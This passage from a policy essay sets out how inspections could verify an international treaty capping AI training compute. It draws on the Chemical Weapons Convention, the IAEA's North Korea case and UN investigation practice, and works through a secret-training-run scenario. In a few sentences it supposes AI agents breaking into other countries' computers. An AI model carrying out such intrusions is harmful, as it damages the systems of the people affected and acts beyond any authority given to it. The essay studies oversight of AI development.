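The CWC's exit rules would not work for AI. They let inspectors examine vehicles leaving a site, but not people or their private cars. That makes sense for drums of chemical agent, but someone could carry a model's weights out in a bag or send them over a network. Scher and colleagues would let officials inspect anyone leaving during the 24 hours before access, which would help catch weights carried out by hand. To detect weights sent over a network, inspectors would need a log of outgoing traffic that was already being kept.

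An operator given even a day's notice could delete its logs. The treaty should therefore make it a breach to destroy any relevant record after receiving notice, and inspectors should bring a list of the files they expect to find, based on hashes the operator deposited earlier.

A state that promises inspectors access to a privately owned data centre needs a law requiring the company to let them in. The CWC's early years show how slow this can be. Trapp notes that the United States was late in passing its implementing legislation, and that almost a third of the parties' initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, more than two years after the convention came into force. Governments should pass these laws before the AI agreement takes effect. Otherwise the first dispute could be held up in a domestic court while logs are lost.

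### What happened when North Korea refused

A treaty can attach consequences to refusing inspectors access, but it cannot force a state to let them in. The IAEA's dispute with North Korea shows how much those consequences can achieve.

A British minister told Parliament that safeguards agreements set no fixed notice period for special inspections (Hansard, 1992). The International Atomic Energy Agency had to consult the state first, and if the matter was urgent, its Board of Governors could call on the state to act without delay.

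The IAEA first tried an informal visit to North Korea because it thought this would be less dramatic. North Korean officials said that taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit but did not refuse outright. When North Korea still had not agreed, the agency invoked its articles on special inspections on 9 January 1993. North Korea resisted but agreed to discuss the matter with a mission, which visited Pyongyang later that month.

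The inspection never took place. On 1 April, 82 days after the agency had invoked the articles, the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also examined the agency's inability to verify that nobody had diverted nuclear material. The board could reach a finding without access to the disputed site because North Korea had already accepted a duty to let the agency check.

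A UNSGM team that is refused access can only report the refusal. An AI investigator should have more power than that, with a deadline of days instead of open-ended consultation. It should still distinguish a finding that a state blocked an inspection from a finding that the state trained a forbidden model.

### Who would do the inspecting

AI expertise is more concentrated than expertise in chemistry. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names on technical publications from six developers, three American and three Chinese, and estimated that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies. They think a much smaller group, probably hundreds, is critical to building the most advanced models.

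This makes a roster of government-nominated experts much weaker for AI than for chemical weapons. In a dispute between the United States and China, the CWC's rule that no inspector may be a national of the accuser or the accused would exclude many of the best candidates. Researchers of other nationalities might still work for a company under investigation, own its shares or hope to join it. Governments without large AI companies could nominate academics, but some of those academics will never have seen a training run on 50,000 chips.

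Not all inspectors need to know how to build such a model, however. Electricians, accountants, digital forensics specialists and police officers can count chips, read meters, preserve files and interview staff, and most countries have these people. The investigator needs only a few people who have worked on large training runs. It could hire them for two or three years, make them sell their shares, and bar them from returning to an inspected company for some time afterwards. It would have to offer them high salaries, because the companies pay well.

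A roster is cheaper than permanent staff, who would be idle between disputes unless the agreement also provided for routine work. The OPCW draws its challenge inspectors from its routine inspectors, so they stay in practice even though no one has been requesting challenge inspections. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) quotes a 2003 request that its staff stay ready for a challenge inspection and report any problems. An AI body whose inspectors read meters and counted chips every week would keep them in practice the same way.

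The investigator's largest funders would have influence over it. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the members of the Executive Council pay the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would fund the people who inspect them. A UN body could spread the cost across all parties, as could a fee on each new AI chip.

An AI investigator could adapt the UNSGM's practice of using several laboratories. Files can be copied exactly, so two teams could examine identical evidence, which is impossible with soil samples. But the operator would fear copies leaving its control, so the teams would probably have to go to the evidence and work one after the other in the same guarded room, comparing results only when both had finished.

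The two teams should also use different software, so that they don't make the same mistakes, and neither should rely on an AI model made by a company under investigation. To find out which teams are good enough, the UN could copy the OPCW's proficiency tests by giving candidates records of training runs whose size it already knew, including some doctored records.

### Facts, blame and the final report

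Leaving blame out of the findings achieves much less in an AI dispute than in a chemical weapons case. The UN could confirm the rocket attack in Ghouta without naming the army responsible, because a crater did not show who fired the rocket. Confirming a forbidden training run in a government's own data centre also establishes who was responsible, so a government that would resist a finding of guilt will resist the fact-finding just as hard.

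If an AI agent broke into another country's computers, attribution would still be a separate question. Investigators might establish that the intrusion happened, and even which model did it, without knowing whether anyone ordered it. In those cases it makes sense to establish the facts first, as the Syria mission did.

In every case, fact-finding should also stay separate from judgments about compliance. Trapp explains that under the CWC, inspectors establish facts and the political bodies decide whether those facts amount to non-compliance. Similarly, AI investigators might report that a run used between 0.9 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a council would decide whether to treat this as a breach of a limit of 10^26. The CWC's negotiators never fully settled who decides whether a state has complied. Some thought each state should judge for itself, and others expected the Executive Council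 to do it. An AI treaty should specify who decides.

The choice matters because the consequences could be violent. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty may, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. They set deadlines of hours and days partly because they hope governments will wait for a ruling before acting. A UNSGM team that wrongly confirms an attack exposes an innocent government to sanctions and disgrace, but an AI investigator's mistake under this draft could kill people. That is a strong reason to define terms such as "probable" in advance and to let dissenting inspectors publish their views.

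Under both the UNSGM and the CWC, every member receives the final report. Under the draft, inspectors would pass only relevant information to its two-member council, which protects secrets but means everyone else would have to trust the two rivals on it. A better arrangement would publish the conclusion, the methods and a description of the access the host gave, and put trade secrets in a confidential annex. The host could ask for deletions, but inspectors should record how much they removed and whether the public version still supports the conclusion.

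### One complaint under two designs

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations and requires states to declare large ones. State B secretly starts a run on 50,000 chips that would reach the limit on day 58. On day 40, State A learns from a supplier that State B's data centre has been running one enormous job for weeks, and complains.

In the on-request design, the UN draws investigators from a roster and has no right of entry, as under the UNSGM. Suppose B argues about the scope of the investigation for half as long as the Syria mission had to wait to enter. In the standing design, a permanent team has the same right of entry as inspectors under the CWC and reaches the country two days after the complaint, and a power meter has been running at the site since it opened.

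| Day of the run | On request | Standing body |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A reports to the Secretary-General | A demands an inspection |
| 42 | He asks A for details and calls experts | Inspectors arrive in B |
| 47 | The team waits while B disputes the scope | Inspectors are inside; the run has used about 8 × 10^25 operations |
| 58 | The run reaches the limit | B has stopped, or crosses the limit in front of the inspectors |
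| 115 | Inspectors enter, 57 days after the run reached the limit | The inspectors' report is probably finished |

On day 47 the standing team would find a run that had not yet broken the limit. B could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and claim it had always planned to stop there. Its only proven breach would then be failing to declare the run, but the inspection would have worked, because the run would have ended below the limit.

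The right of entry accounts for most of the difference. If the UN took a week to bring rostered experts to B and B then had to admit them within 108 hours, they would be inside by day 52, when the run would have reached about 9 × 10^25 operations. Permanent inspectors would save only about five days. They are more useful for the meter, because somebody has to install it, check it and notice when it stops sending data.

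If B is innocent and the chips were answering customers' questions, the standing design clears it within weeks, but B has to accept inspectors in its data centre. Under the other design, B stays under suspicion until at least day 115, partly through its own fault.

If B refuses to let investigators in, neither design stops the run. If a treaty required B to admit them, the council could find B in breach for refusing. At the speed of the North Korean case, that finding would come on about day 122, so an AI council would need to decide within days. Even then, B might finish the run while other governments discussed sanctions.

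The example depends on a fairly high limit. The same 50,000 chips would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations in only 14 hours, and no inspection that began with a complaint could catch the run in progress. This is why their draft relies on permanent monitoring and prior approval. Challenge inspections would mainly serve to find undeclared data centres.

### What governments would accept

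The United States would be the hardest to persuade. In November 2026 Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. He called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it. By contrast, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded that month to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But she did not ask for a UN inspector, and a national pause would not need one.

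American opponents of UN control have substantive arguments beyond calling it "globalist". American companies own many of the most valuable models, so inspections would expose more American secrets than any other country's. Washington might also fear that it would comply while a rival hid its chips, and the technology to detect hidden chips is not ready.

China has been warmer towards the UN. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative backed discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. But admitting inspectors is a much bigger step than supporting an institution, and China wants UNSGM investigations to be as unintrusive as possible. Nobody has yet proposed a right of entry for AI inspectors, so it is not known whether China would accept one.

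*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* records that Guterres expressed support in 2023 for an international AI organisation similar to the IAEA. He has no power to create one. A UN body would give countries without large AI companies a way to find out what the superpowers are doing, and these countries would have few secrets of their own to expose. A General Assembly majority for some kind of fact-finding is therefore easier to imagine than American or Chinese consent to it.

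Washington and Beijing might prefer to inspect each other without the UN. The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly allows any two parties to arrange inspections between themselves, and an AI agreement could do the same. Their new dialogue has more modest aims. According to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* in Mint, Scott Bessent wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. That channel could handle the first stage of a dispute, in which one government asks another for an explanation. Scher and colleagues would require an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an answer within five days, which is half the time the convention allows for an answer.

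The UN could begin with incidents in which AI systems attack a country's computers. The General Assembly could ask the Secretary-General to investigate these at the victim's request, as it asked him in 1980 to investigate reports of chemical attacks. This would not require a treaty or a new agency, and no state could veto the resolution. The victim would host the investigators, as Iran did in 1984, so consent would be easy to get and the team could copy the damaged systems on the first day. The team would still have to ask a company in another country for transcripts showing what its AI agents had done.
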